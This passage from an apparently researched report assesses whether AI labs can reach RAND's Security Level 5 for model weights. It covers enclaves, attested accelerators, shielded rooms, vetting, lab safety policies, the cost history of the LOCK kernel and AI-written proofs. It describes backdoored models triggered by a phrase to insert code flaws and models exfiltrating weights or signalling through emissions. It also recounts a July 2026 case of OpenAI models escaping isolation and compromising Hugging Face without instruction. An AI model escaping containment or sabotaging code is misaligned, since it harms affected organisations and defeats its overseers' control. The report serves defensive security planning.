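The draft confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. A company that wants to move more data than the outbound limit allows has to send disks. A courier carrying 2 terabytes would move as much in one trip as the 1-megabit link could in half a year. The delay between deliveries would still be a problem for training one model at several sites, because the sites need to exchange updates during training. Thiergart and colleagues offer one "speculative" solution for some kinds of training, in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day. They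 accept that training across sites may turn out to be infeasible under their rules.

Other parts of the SL5 network may use long-distance links if the traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Each must also be certified under FIPS 140, a scheme that Ross Anderson criticised for examining hardware and ignoring software. Using two manufacturers reduces the risk from this gap, but both products could have weaknesses that the certification does not cover.

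The draft also leaves open whether any such link can withstand an attack by a capable state. The NSA certifies stronger encryption devices for the government and its contractors, but a lab could use them only with the government's cooperation.

### Chips that do not trust their own computer

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. An ordinary computer, called the host, sends data and instructions to each group of accelerators. The host runs a large operating system that nobody has analysed completely. On a conventional machine, the host can read the accelerators' memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can copy the model's weights.

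Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep the weights secret even from a host that an attacker controls. In their design, this happens in five steps:

1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its built-in software.
2. It uses a key embedded during manufacture to prove its identity, and the software it is running, to whoever holds the encrypted weights. Engineers call this attestation.
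3. The holder checks the proof and sends the weights, still encrypted, through the host.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the weights and runs signed code on them.
5. It encrypts anything that must remain secret before giving the host access again.

This would remove the host's operating system from the trusted computing base for the secrecy of the weights. The accelerator and the code running on it would still have to be trusted, but that is much better than trusting everything on the machine. Irregular, a security company that has published a paper on the subject with Anthropic, calls this kind of protected execution a promising part of a system for securing weights.

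Chips on the market do not match the design. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory and check code, and commercial makers do not claim protection against physical attacks. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the host's processor from the trusted computing base. This suggests that the idea is feasible, but not that a manufacturer will sell it in time.

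The accelerators must also encrypt everything they send to one another. According to VentureBeat, these connections can carry 260 terabytes a second in Nvidia's newer Rubin racks, so an unencrypted copy of the 2-terabyte model could pass between chips in less than a hundredth of a second.

Labs also use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that Google's chips do not yet support this type of protection. A lab might therefore have to keep its most sensitive model off some of the hardware it has paid for.

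The labs therefore depend on manufacturers changing their products, as the Pentagon once did. The labs are in a stronger position than the Pentagon was because they buy a large share of the most advanced accelerators, whereas Digital Equipment sold most of its computers to customers with no interest in a security kernel. But a manufacturer must add these features before it finalises the chip's design, so labs that want them in 2028 must already be asking for them. The labs must also trust the factory. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who altered the chip during manufacture could bypass all the other protections, and inspecting a sample of chips would not necessarily reveal the change.

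### Classified rooms without the government

Every part of the SL5 network must be in a building that follows an applicable subset of ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete barrier. The draft bans wireless devices, and it bans windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

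Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires shielding around both the rooms and the racks that hold protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified sites, so few labs are likely to have this shielding already.

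The government inspects and approves its own classified rooms, but under the draft, a company's chief security officer or site manager would approve the company's rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would provide any meaningful assurance, and there is good reason to doubt it. The Common Criteria at least required the seller to hire an outside laboratory.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, or SenLs, according to how close they get to the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest.

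| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, criminal record checks and audits of the person's accounts |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees, notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Close monitoring of work with protected systems, special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

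Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A spy who bribed one technician to carry out a disk would also need to bribe or deceive a colleague.

This is still weaker than government vetting. A private employer can use only information it can lawfully obtain, which would not normally include intelligence files on foreign agents. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely an employer can monitor staff, and it is unclear how to check people from other countries to the same standard. Thiergart and colleagues consider their scheme the best private companies can do and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5.

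Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with AI companies to secure their most advanced models, including by helping with vetting. If the agencies follow through, labs could get checks that they cannot carry out themselves, but only if they choose to take part.

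### Data that an attacker has prepared

A lab cannot isolate its network completely, because training requires new data from outside. An attacker can put harmful examples in that data. A model trained on them might behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and then insert a flaw into the code it is writing.

The draft requires the lab to hold all incoming data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it. People then review what the tools flag, or at least a sample of it. The screening works only if the tools recognise the harmful examples, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They ask labs to fund research on the problem, but they acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

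The gap is more serious for sabotage than for theft. If a poisoned model tried to send out its own weights, the outbound limit would still slow it down, but the draft sets no similar limit on the damage the model could do to research inside the network. The draft also leaves out measures designed specifically for models that misbehave without an attacker's help, although it treats such models as a kind of insider threat and many of its other protections would apply to them.

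### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's 2026 design for a highly secure data centre avoids several of these problems because it is only for inference, which means running a trained model. RAND describes the data centre as an SL5 facility and says operators could build it now with proven technologies.

The design has three main elements. First, engineers divide the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. Second, they connect parts with data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode can be an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Data can move to the more secret side but cannot return by the same route, which physically enforces the Bell–LaPadula rule against writing down.

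A user has to send a question in and get an answer out, so one-way links are not enough on their own. RAND therefore proposes that the separate parts communicate through formally verified protocols, which are rules for exchanging data that engineers have proved to meet a specification. It also proposes giving the components as few features as possible and using formal methods for those that need high assurance.

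RAND's proposal is much closer to what Roger Schell and the other builders wanted than the task force's draft is. Boeing's rebuilt helicopter survived attacks, which is evidence that partitioning and verification work, but those attacks did not test protection against spying. RAND has not built its data centre, and recommends that others begin detailed designs and prototypes. Autodin II also looked achievable when it was a proposal built around a kernel and formal verification.

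This requires accepting limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software makes assurance easier, as it does for bank cards, but it suits an organisation using a finished model better than one developing the next.

RAND's conclusion is therefore good support for the narrower claim that a lab or government agency that started soon could plausibly have somewhere safe to run a finished model by 2028 or 2029. It gives much less support to the task force's larger aim of protecting a lab while it trains models and does research.

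### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, one of the main researchers behind RAND's five security levels, thinks the government must pay for much of the preparation. Companies would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole or tampered with their models, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind its competitors. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a two- to three-year programme that the White House would coordinate across the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also argues that securing the labs is a national security responsibility and should not be left as a private business decision.

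Much of Nevo's programme would develop tools that labs do not have. The NSA would help companies examine the software they already use, which at a leading lab can run to billions of lines. DARPA would work on rewriting insecure software automatically and on formal verification that people could use without special training. Other agencies would release government technology for making tamper-resistant chips and set up facilities to test whether AI hardware leaks secrets.

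Nevo proposes that the government improve staff screening, changing employment law if necessary. The rules for nuclear power plants are a precedent. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. These attacks would supply some of the evidence that the task force's draft lacks. Unlike an auditor hired by a lab, the attackers would not depend on the lab for payment.

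For buildings, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, followed by small pilot centres that could run models but not do the main training. The pilots would let engineers solve problems before full-scale construction. They could also secure a model in an emergency if a lab discovered only after training it how dangerous or valuable it was. The government would later build full-size SL5 centres for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

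All three stages seem unlikely to finish within the sprint's two to three years, so the pilots are the more realistic goal for 2028 or 2029. The plan also needs steady support from many agencies. Project Guardian lost its funding in 1976, even though it needed far less money from fewer sponsors.

The sprint might survive a cut better than Project Guardian did. Nevo argues that each measure would be useful even without the others, and that developing the tools would not slow AI research because labs would not have to use them all immediately. A better screening process or a shielded rack would still be useful if the government never built the large centres, whereas a kernel that is 40 percent verified is of very little use to a customer.

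Nevo helped write the RAND report that defined SL5, and the task force took its definition from that report, so the proposals from Nevo, RAND and the task force are not independent judgments that SL5 is achievable. The people involved have studied the problem more closely than almost anyone else, but they chose to work on it because they thought something could be done.

### Ideas in people's heads

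A secure machine protects only what is inside it, but a lab's advantage also depends on what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a lab could protect the techniques and design knowledge that make its models better or cheaper to train. It reports that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of ideas would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance.

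Ideas are much harder to contain than weights. They appear in code, documents and messages. People also remember them and can give away the main point in conversation. A 5,000-word explanation of a new training method would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in a quarter of a second, so an outbound limit that delayed the theft of the weights for years would do almost nothing to protect the method.

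Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways ideas could leak. The experts they consulted thought that approaches through people were highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also leak ideas without a spy's involvement, by revealing too much at a conference or in casual conversation.

The main defence is to divide up knowledge, so that fewer people understand the whole method and each document is available in fewer places. The report describes five levels of protection for ideas, which match RAND's five levels for model weights. Normal good practice meets much of what the lower levels require. At the top two levels, a lab might need separate shielded offices for different teams, vetting to the government's standard, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

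A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas. It might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. The task force's draft covers research as well as weights, but lets a lab choose its building requirements according to whether it is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about stolen ideas and sabotage. Two labs could therefore both say they had reached SL5 while meeting quite different building requirements.

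Protecting the weights by 2028 or 2029 is more achievable than protecting ideas. A lab can keep the weights in a few rooms and control every way out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strong protection for ideas to interfere more with everyday work, because it has to cover conversations and documents throughout the company.

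## The view that competition will keep labs short of Security Level 5

A lab that could carry out the whole SL5 plan might still decide not to. SL5 would cost the lab money and slow its research, while much of the benefit would go to other people, and a rival that skipped SL5 would gain an advantage. Sceptics therefore expect AI companies to stop short of it, much as computer manufacturers stopped short of high assurance when it made their products late and expensive.

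The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, sees this happening in data centres already under construction. Its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that AI data centres are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". Companies are building faster than ever, and it is simpler and cheaper to design protection in than to add it later. A lab that waits until its models are automating research may have to rebuild in a hurry or accept weaker protection and label it SL5.

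### Who pays and who benefits

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, like Sella Nevo, expect private firms to spend too little on security because the firms do not bear the full cost of a breach. A foreign state that stole a lab's best model could use it against the lab's country or help its own companies undercut the lab's competitors, and the lab would not have to pay for that damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that SL5 would cost a lab $5 billion and cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would do $100 billion of harm, including $10 billion to the lab. The protection would then be worth $20 billion to society as a whole, which justifies the cost. But it would be worth only $2 billion to the lab, which would end up $3 billion worse off if it paid for SL5.

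The choice is harder if a second lab has an equally good model and spends nothing on SL5. That lab can put the $5 billion it saves into research and release its next model sooner. A thief who can't get into the first lab can steal from the second instead, so most of the $20 billion benefit disappears. On these numbers, even a public-spirited lab would hesitate to adopt SL5 first.

Competition affects SL5 differently from the way it affected the Orange Book systems, which vendors had to sell to purchasing officers who might prefer something cheaper. A lab with SL5 has to keep up in research with rivals that continue working while its own staff wait for someone to approve their code or for a courier to bring a disk.

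Choosing a site involves a similar conflict, because a company that builds abroad keeps all the savings but bears only part of the risk to national security. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules and investment, and agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 could put some of the most advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that ordinary commercial decisions about location do not account for the national security risks. A host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data. Data centres can also come under attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

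### What the labs have promised

The leading labs publish policies on what protections they will add as their models become more capable. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. None of the three has committed to reaching SL5 on its own.

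| Lab | Policy and date | Security promised | Trigger | Weakened, postponed or conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Published safety goals and reports on risk | Thresholds for abilities such as AI research and weapons development | Some measures, including a RAND security level, depend on rivals since February 2026 |
| Google | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | SL2+ (RAND's SL2 with extra measures), SL3 or SL4 | SL2+ for serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; SL3 for substantially faster AI progress; SL4 for automating a research team | Google may instead accept security that matches other labs' |
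| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, and the governance framework, 28 May 2026 | A list of controls and outside audits, with no RAND level | "High" capability; further safeguards during development at "Critical" | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |

Google's policy is the easiest to compare with the task force's plan. The task force wants SL5 for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Google recommends SL4 for a model that can, for about the same cost, do all the work of any of its teams improving AI capabilities. It also says that the whole field must adopt this level, and that its security recommendations are of limited use otherwise.

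Google also allows itself to meet the requirement by judging that its security matches what other labs apply to similar models. This is reasonable if a thief would go to the least protected lab. But if every lab used the same test, each could point to the others and none would have to strengthen its security first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises less. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It says it might fall behind if it kept them alone, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

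That is very close to what the sceptics predicted. A more charitable reading is possible, because RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that a company would probably need help from the national security community, and a promise that a company cannot keep alone gives little protection. Anthropic has also added some outside oversight. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to ask for external reviews of its risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

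An earlier change is harder to attribute to rivals' actions. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the standard it applies to models above certain capability thresholds. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. SL5 has to cover both groups, because a spy agency that cannot break into a network will try to recruit someone who works there.

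OpenAI's promise is the hardest to place on RAND's scale because it lists sensible practices, such as encrypting the weights and requiring more than one person to approve access, but not the attackers they are meant to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, recommended that the company aim for at least the option of SL5 and publish a plan. OpenAI did set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It would have to announce the change, find that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival.

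Promises are also easier to find than evidence of what labs do. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. In October 2024 Anthropic described planned controls that included planting fake model weights to catch intruders and searching for listening devices, and said many of its planned measures were already in place. OpenAI cites outside audits. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which RAND level any of the labs has reached. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes Google's move to SL2+ as welcome but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

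### What existing standards miss

The audits OpenAI cites test its controls against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a widely used scheme for service companies. The Foundation for American Innovation compared both with several NIST standards, including SP 800-53, and with the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It considered how well they would suit a data centre that one company owns and uses to train its most advanced models, and found that they work well in the settings they were written for but that none was designed for AI training.

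Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences at the boundary, where equipment can inspect incoming and outgoing traffic. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between the machines inside. The networks that link accelerators have no points where a defender could inspect this traffic, and monitoring tools used in ordinary offices may not handle the volume.

Operators also use a separate management system to restart machines and update their built-in software. An attacker who takes over this system may be able to spread through the whole cluster, so the foundation recommends isolating it and giving it the strictest protection.

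Saved copies of the model are another weak point. A training run can last for months, so engineers regularly save the unfinished model to resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy that somebody could steal or alter. The foundation says existing standards do not cover checkpoints well enough. A lab could therefore pass a conventional audit without adequately protecting its most valuable files.

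The remaining gaps make security costlier for the lab. A company that suspects an intrusion may have to stop an expensive cluster while it investigates. Accelerators, network cards and switches each add software to the trusted computing base. Few companies make this hardware, so labs are less likely to be able to use their purchasing power to get more secure chips.

The lack of a suitable standard also reduces the reward for good security. A lab that spends heavily on security cannot easily prove this to investors, insurers or customers, who then have no reason to prefer it to a lab that spends less. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want a standard for AI data centres partly so that companies can show what they have done to secure them.

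### Break-ins at AI companies

Outsiders may not hear about a successful attack, so the public record is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

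OpenAI disclosed much more about a July 2026 intrusion by its own models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to measure the risk fully. The models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then, without being told to, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

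Two months earlier, OpenAI's governance framework had listed isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections among its protections. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI also fell behind its own timetable for updating its rules. In 2025 it said it expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*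 (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI did delay its own research to tighten security after the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and left many Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter rules. It blamed the new security requirements for "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring added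 roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the activity it covered.

The episode counts against a simple version of the sceptics' argument, because OpenAI, a leading lab, slowed its research while its rivals were free to carry on. Sceptics can still point out that it accepted these burdens only after a public failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of a model with access to tools.

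### The labs' own interest in security

The incentive argument depends on how much of the harm from a theft would fall on the lab. In the invented example, a lab that stood to lose $30 billion instead of $10 billion would value the protection at $6 billion and would buy it, unless a rival's head start cost the lab more than the difference between that value and the protection's price.

Labs probably do have more to lose than the computer manufacturers of the 1980s did. If a VAX computer had leaked Top Secret files, Digital Equipment might have lost some customers, but the secrets belonged to the government. A lab owns its weights and has spent a great deal of money producing them.

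This gives a lab good reason to stop industrial spies, who belong at SL3 on RAND's scale, and perhaps to go further. It is a weaker reason to pay for SL5, because a state might steal a model for its military or intelligence services and never compete with the lab. A stolen model also loses commercial value once the lab replaces it, so a company may be satisfied with delaying a thief for a year, while its government would want a much longer delay.

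Labs also need better security to contain their own models, a private reason that the manufacturers did not have. After the July break-in, OpenAI began separating its research workloads so that one compromised part could not by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. It also cut back permanent access rights and continuously tested the new boundaries with its own models.

These measures overlap with the partitions and enclaves in the SL5 draft. An escaped model can halt a lab's research, as OpenAI found, so even a selfish company has reason to build some of these defenses. But a system that contains a model would not necessarily stop a spy who has recruited an engineer or tampered with a chip at the factory. A lab acting only out of self-interest could therefore adopt some of the measures SL5 requires but omit the most expensive ones.

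Labs can also put safety ahead of their commercial plans, even under heavy competitive pressure. After the break-in, OpenAI paused training of models it intended to release, and it said that its largest training run would wait until it had more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend).

The parallel with SL5 is imperfect. Evidence that a model is aligned doesn't show whether a spy could steal its weights. A faulty model may also embarrass the company that sells it, while a theft may remain secret. And the training pause lasted only two weeks, whereas SL5 would slow a lab's researchers for as long as the protections stayed on.

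By October OpenAI was asking governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. A company would ask for this if it were willing to pay for security but afraid of being the only one to do so.

### Whether SL5 is the right aim

Labs might also be right to stop short of SL5, because stealing the weights is only one way to obtain a model's abilities. A lab that spent billions on blocking it might leave easier routes open.

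One such route is distillation, or copying a model through normal use. The copier opens accounts with the lab, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains another model to imitate the answers. Nobody has to enter the data centre, and the outbound limit in the SL5 draft does not prevent the copying, because the lab sends those answers to customers on purpose. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a notice of 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

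Distillation is an imperfect substitute for theft, because the imitation can fall short of the original and the lab can look for suspicious accounts and close them. The lab can also decline to sell access, which leaves outsiders with no way to query the model. The task force expects labs to do this with their most valuable models, keeping them for internal research. The possibility of distillation is therefore a good reason not to pay for SL5 protection for a model that anyone can use, but it has little bearing on whether to protect an internal one.

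Leaked ideas are a more serious problem, because a rival with enough computing power could use them to train its own model without stealing any weights. However, a rival that steals the weights gets a working model immediately, so a lab that cannot protect its ideas may still gain a useful delay by protecting its weights.

Openly released models also reduce the benefit of security. Few thieves would mount a billion-dollar operation to steal something only slightly better than a model they can download. Google says it may lower its recommended security levels if models with similar abilities and weaker protection are already public, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. How much open models reduce the benefit of security depends on how far they trail the labs' best models. A lead of a few months may be worth a great deal if the model speeds up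 the development of its successors, though it may be worth little in a chatbot.

Google also argues that society can adapt. It thinks that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but that defenders could use AI to automate their own work. It therefore considers security above SL2+ probably not worth the harm to innovation. On this view, labs and governments would do more good by spending some of the money for SL5 on preparing for a world in which such models are widespread.

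That argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where Google accepts that defences can be hard to build. Google instead recommends SL2+ there on the grounds that the people such a model would help most have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it, while the states that could steal it need less help. But this assumes that a state would keep the stolen model to itself. If the state's security were poor, or one of its officials sold a copy, the model could still reach the people it would help most.

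All these arguments are weaker for a model that can automate AI research. Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly develop much more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. It recommends "exceptional security" at that point despite the harm to innovation, but nothing above SL4. Google and the task force therefore agree about which model most needs protecting, but disagree about whether a lab must plan for the few operations that a leading state makes its top priority.

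## Whether assurance can become cheap and fast enough

Planning for those few operations would be easier to justify if strong assurance cost less. Bernard Peters guessed in 1967 that a properly secured operating system would cost at most 10 percent more than an ordinary one. LOCK, the kernel behind the email guard that the NSA adopted, has an unusually detailed record of the real cost. Its developers worked under a government contract and had to log their hours against more than 300 tasks. Smith (2001) sorted those hours in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* to find out how much the A1 requirements had added to the cost.

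### What LOCK cost and what it found

LOCK cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. Its trusted computing base had almost 116,000 lines of code, roughly six times as many as SCOMP's kernel and trusted software combined. Programmers spent 64,448 hours on the detailed design, writing and testing of that code. The formal work added 37,581 hours, or 58 percent, for the specifications, the proofs and a partial comparison of the specifications with the code. High assurance added 26 percent to the labour cost of all LOCK's software, a figure that includes extra checks on a built-in encryption device.

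These figures are rough. Smith thinks 58 percent may be too high, because the trusted software also used some of the programme's general engineering and testing hours. But it could instead be too low, because the team compared only part of the code with its specification and never paid for an A1 evaluation. Writing code to a strict specification may itself have been slow. The team produced 1.8 lines of trusted code an hour, compared with about 4 for the Unix-like kernel that ran on top of it and needed less assurance. However, the team had adapted that kernel from an existing one.

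The 58 percent premium was far more than Peters expected, but it was not prohibitive. If spending was proportional to hours worked, the formal work cost about $3.5 million. That is more than $115,000 per machine when spread over 30 machines, slightly more than Honeywell sold of the original SCOMP, but only about $350 when spread over 10,000. The cost per machine depended mostly on the number of buyers, which fits Lipner's explanation of the failure better than the idea that proof was simply unaffordable. Security also did little to slow LOCK, which ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the same supplier's ordinary Unix machine, with the help of an extra processor that handled security decisions.

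The formal work was good at finding the flaws it was meant to find. Smith's figures for flaws in multilevel security are:

| Activity | Share of assurance effort | Share of these flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 19% | 21% |
| Formal design specifications | 27% | 25% |
| Matching specifications to code | 12% | 18% |
| Proofs | 8% | 25% |
| Integration and testing | 34% | 11% |

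The three formal activities (the middle rows) found 68 percent of the flaws for 47 percent of the effort. The proofs look efficient, but they could not have been done without the formal specification they work from. The figures understate the value of testing, because LOCK was a research project and did little of it. When the team later wrote systematic tests for the email guard, they uncovered numerous flaws in the same mechanisms.

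Turning LOCK into the guard took about two years and $9 million. The first release had 1,531 reported flaws, about 300 of them inherited from LOCK. In a 90-day sample of about 205 flaws, only 24 (12 percent) concerned multilevel security, although the paper's abstract says that formal methods could have detected 14 percent. The formal team found 39 of the sampled flaws (19 percent), including some it was not looking for. The other flaws mattered too, because LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use. About half the effort of building the guard went into making it faster and more reliable.

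The formal analysis of the first guard was also irrelevant to the guard's main job, as Smith acknowledges. A guard has to pass approved messages from a Secret network to an Unclassified one. The Bell–LaPadula rules forbid this, so the guard's software bypassed them. The proofs established that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it. Later releases added a specification of how the guard itself should behave.

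Secure Computing, the small company that Honeywell had spun off to continue LOCK, decided not to risk an A1 evaluation because the evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions, even though government reviewers had already read its documents. Instead, it gave the documents directly to customers, who used them along with independent testing to approve the guard for their own sites. These customers evidently valued the evidence more than the grade. For a small company, the unpredictable cost of the evaluation was a bigger obstacle than the cost of the proofs, which it had already paid.

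### Proving the code itself

LOCK's proofs, like all A1 proofs, covered the design rather than the code. The team tried to write formal specifications close to the code, but the specifications became too complex for the team's software. The tools had trouble even with the design proofs. One mathematician ran three computers at once to check three proofs, and some of the team doubted that the theorem prover was logically sound.

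Proving code was much slower. Specialists in the early 1980s managed perhaps two to six lines a day. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements. If each statement counts as a line, proving all of it would have taken 8,300 to 25,000 working days, or 38 to 114 person-years at 220 days a year. Ten people would have needed four to eleven years, and fewer than 200 people had the training. Even without such a proof, Digital Equipment's product was already out of date after nine years, so the Orange Book was right not to require one.

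The seL4 kernel, which later protected Boeing's helicopter, showed that a complete proof of a small kernel's code was possible. *Leanstral and the Economics of Proof* (Brendan, 2026) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per day, no faster than in the early 1980s. Assuming a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C. LOCK's formal work took a similar effort, about 21 person-years at eight hours a day, but it produced a design proof rather than a code proof, for a system more than ten times the size.

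Verification has nevertheless spread to products where the code is small and mistakes are expensive. SRI International (2025), which has its own research programme in the field, says engineers verify microprocessors, separation kernels (which keep programs apart) and cryptographic libraries "almost routinely". Some verified code is also fast. Lean (2026), a presentation on the proof-checking language of that name, describes a verified component that Amazon uses to protect privacy by adding random noise to data. For one common type of noise, the component runs more than twice as fast as a widely available alternative.

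### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs is an unusually good task for an AI model because a computer can check the result. Proof checkers such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq accept a step only if it follows from what came before under fixed rules. The model can try thousands of steps that fail, and nobody needs to trust or even read the proof that passes, though people do need to read the statement it proves.

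Not long ago the models still needed an expert beside them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at a company that specialises in verification, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could finish many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager" to get through a whole proof. Several results from 2026 show how far this has moved:

- In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reported that a small model proved 51.67 percent of the seL4 theorems in its test. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, on a different sample, so the two are only loosely comparable.
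- In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents did better than systems that researchers had built specially for proving software correct.
- In August, *Vero* (2026) tested agents on whole software repositories, and they completed 82 attempts in full. They settled on an implementation early and spent the remaining time on proofs. When a proof got stuck, they kept working on it and did not rewrite the code in a form that would be easier to prove.

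xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, is the most useful comparison with the old kernels. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude agents to verify its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, including the time spent inventing the method. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification. It runs on several processors at once, has a file system, and has to survive power failures.

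The hard part is that one processor may change data while a function on another is using it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by tracking ownership. A function may change a piece of memory only if the proof shows that the function owns it, and taking a lock transfers ownership to the function that takes it. For a function that adds one to a shared counter, an agent proves that taking the lock gives the function the counter, that the next few instructions add one, and that releasing the lock gives the counter back. A general theorem guarantees that pieces proved this way remain correct together, however the processors' steps interleave, so the agents can work on hundreds of functions separately.

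The proof covers the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. This partly solves two of the hard problems on Roger Schell's list: hidden functions in programming tools and the match between code and specification.

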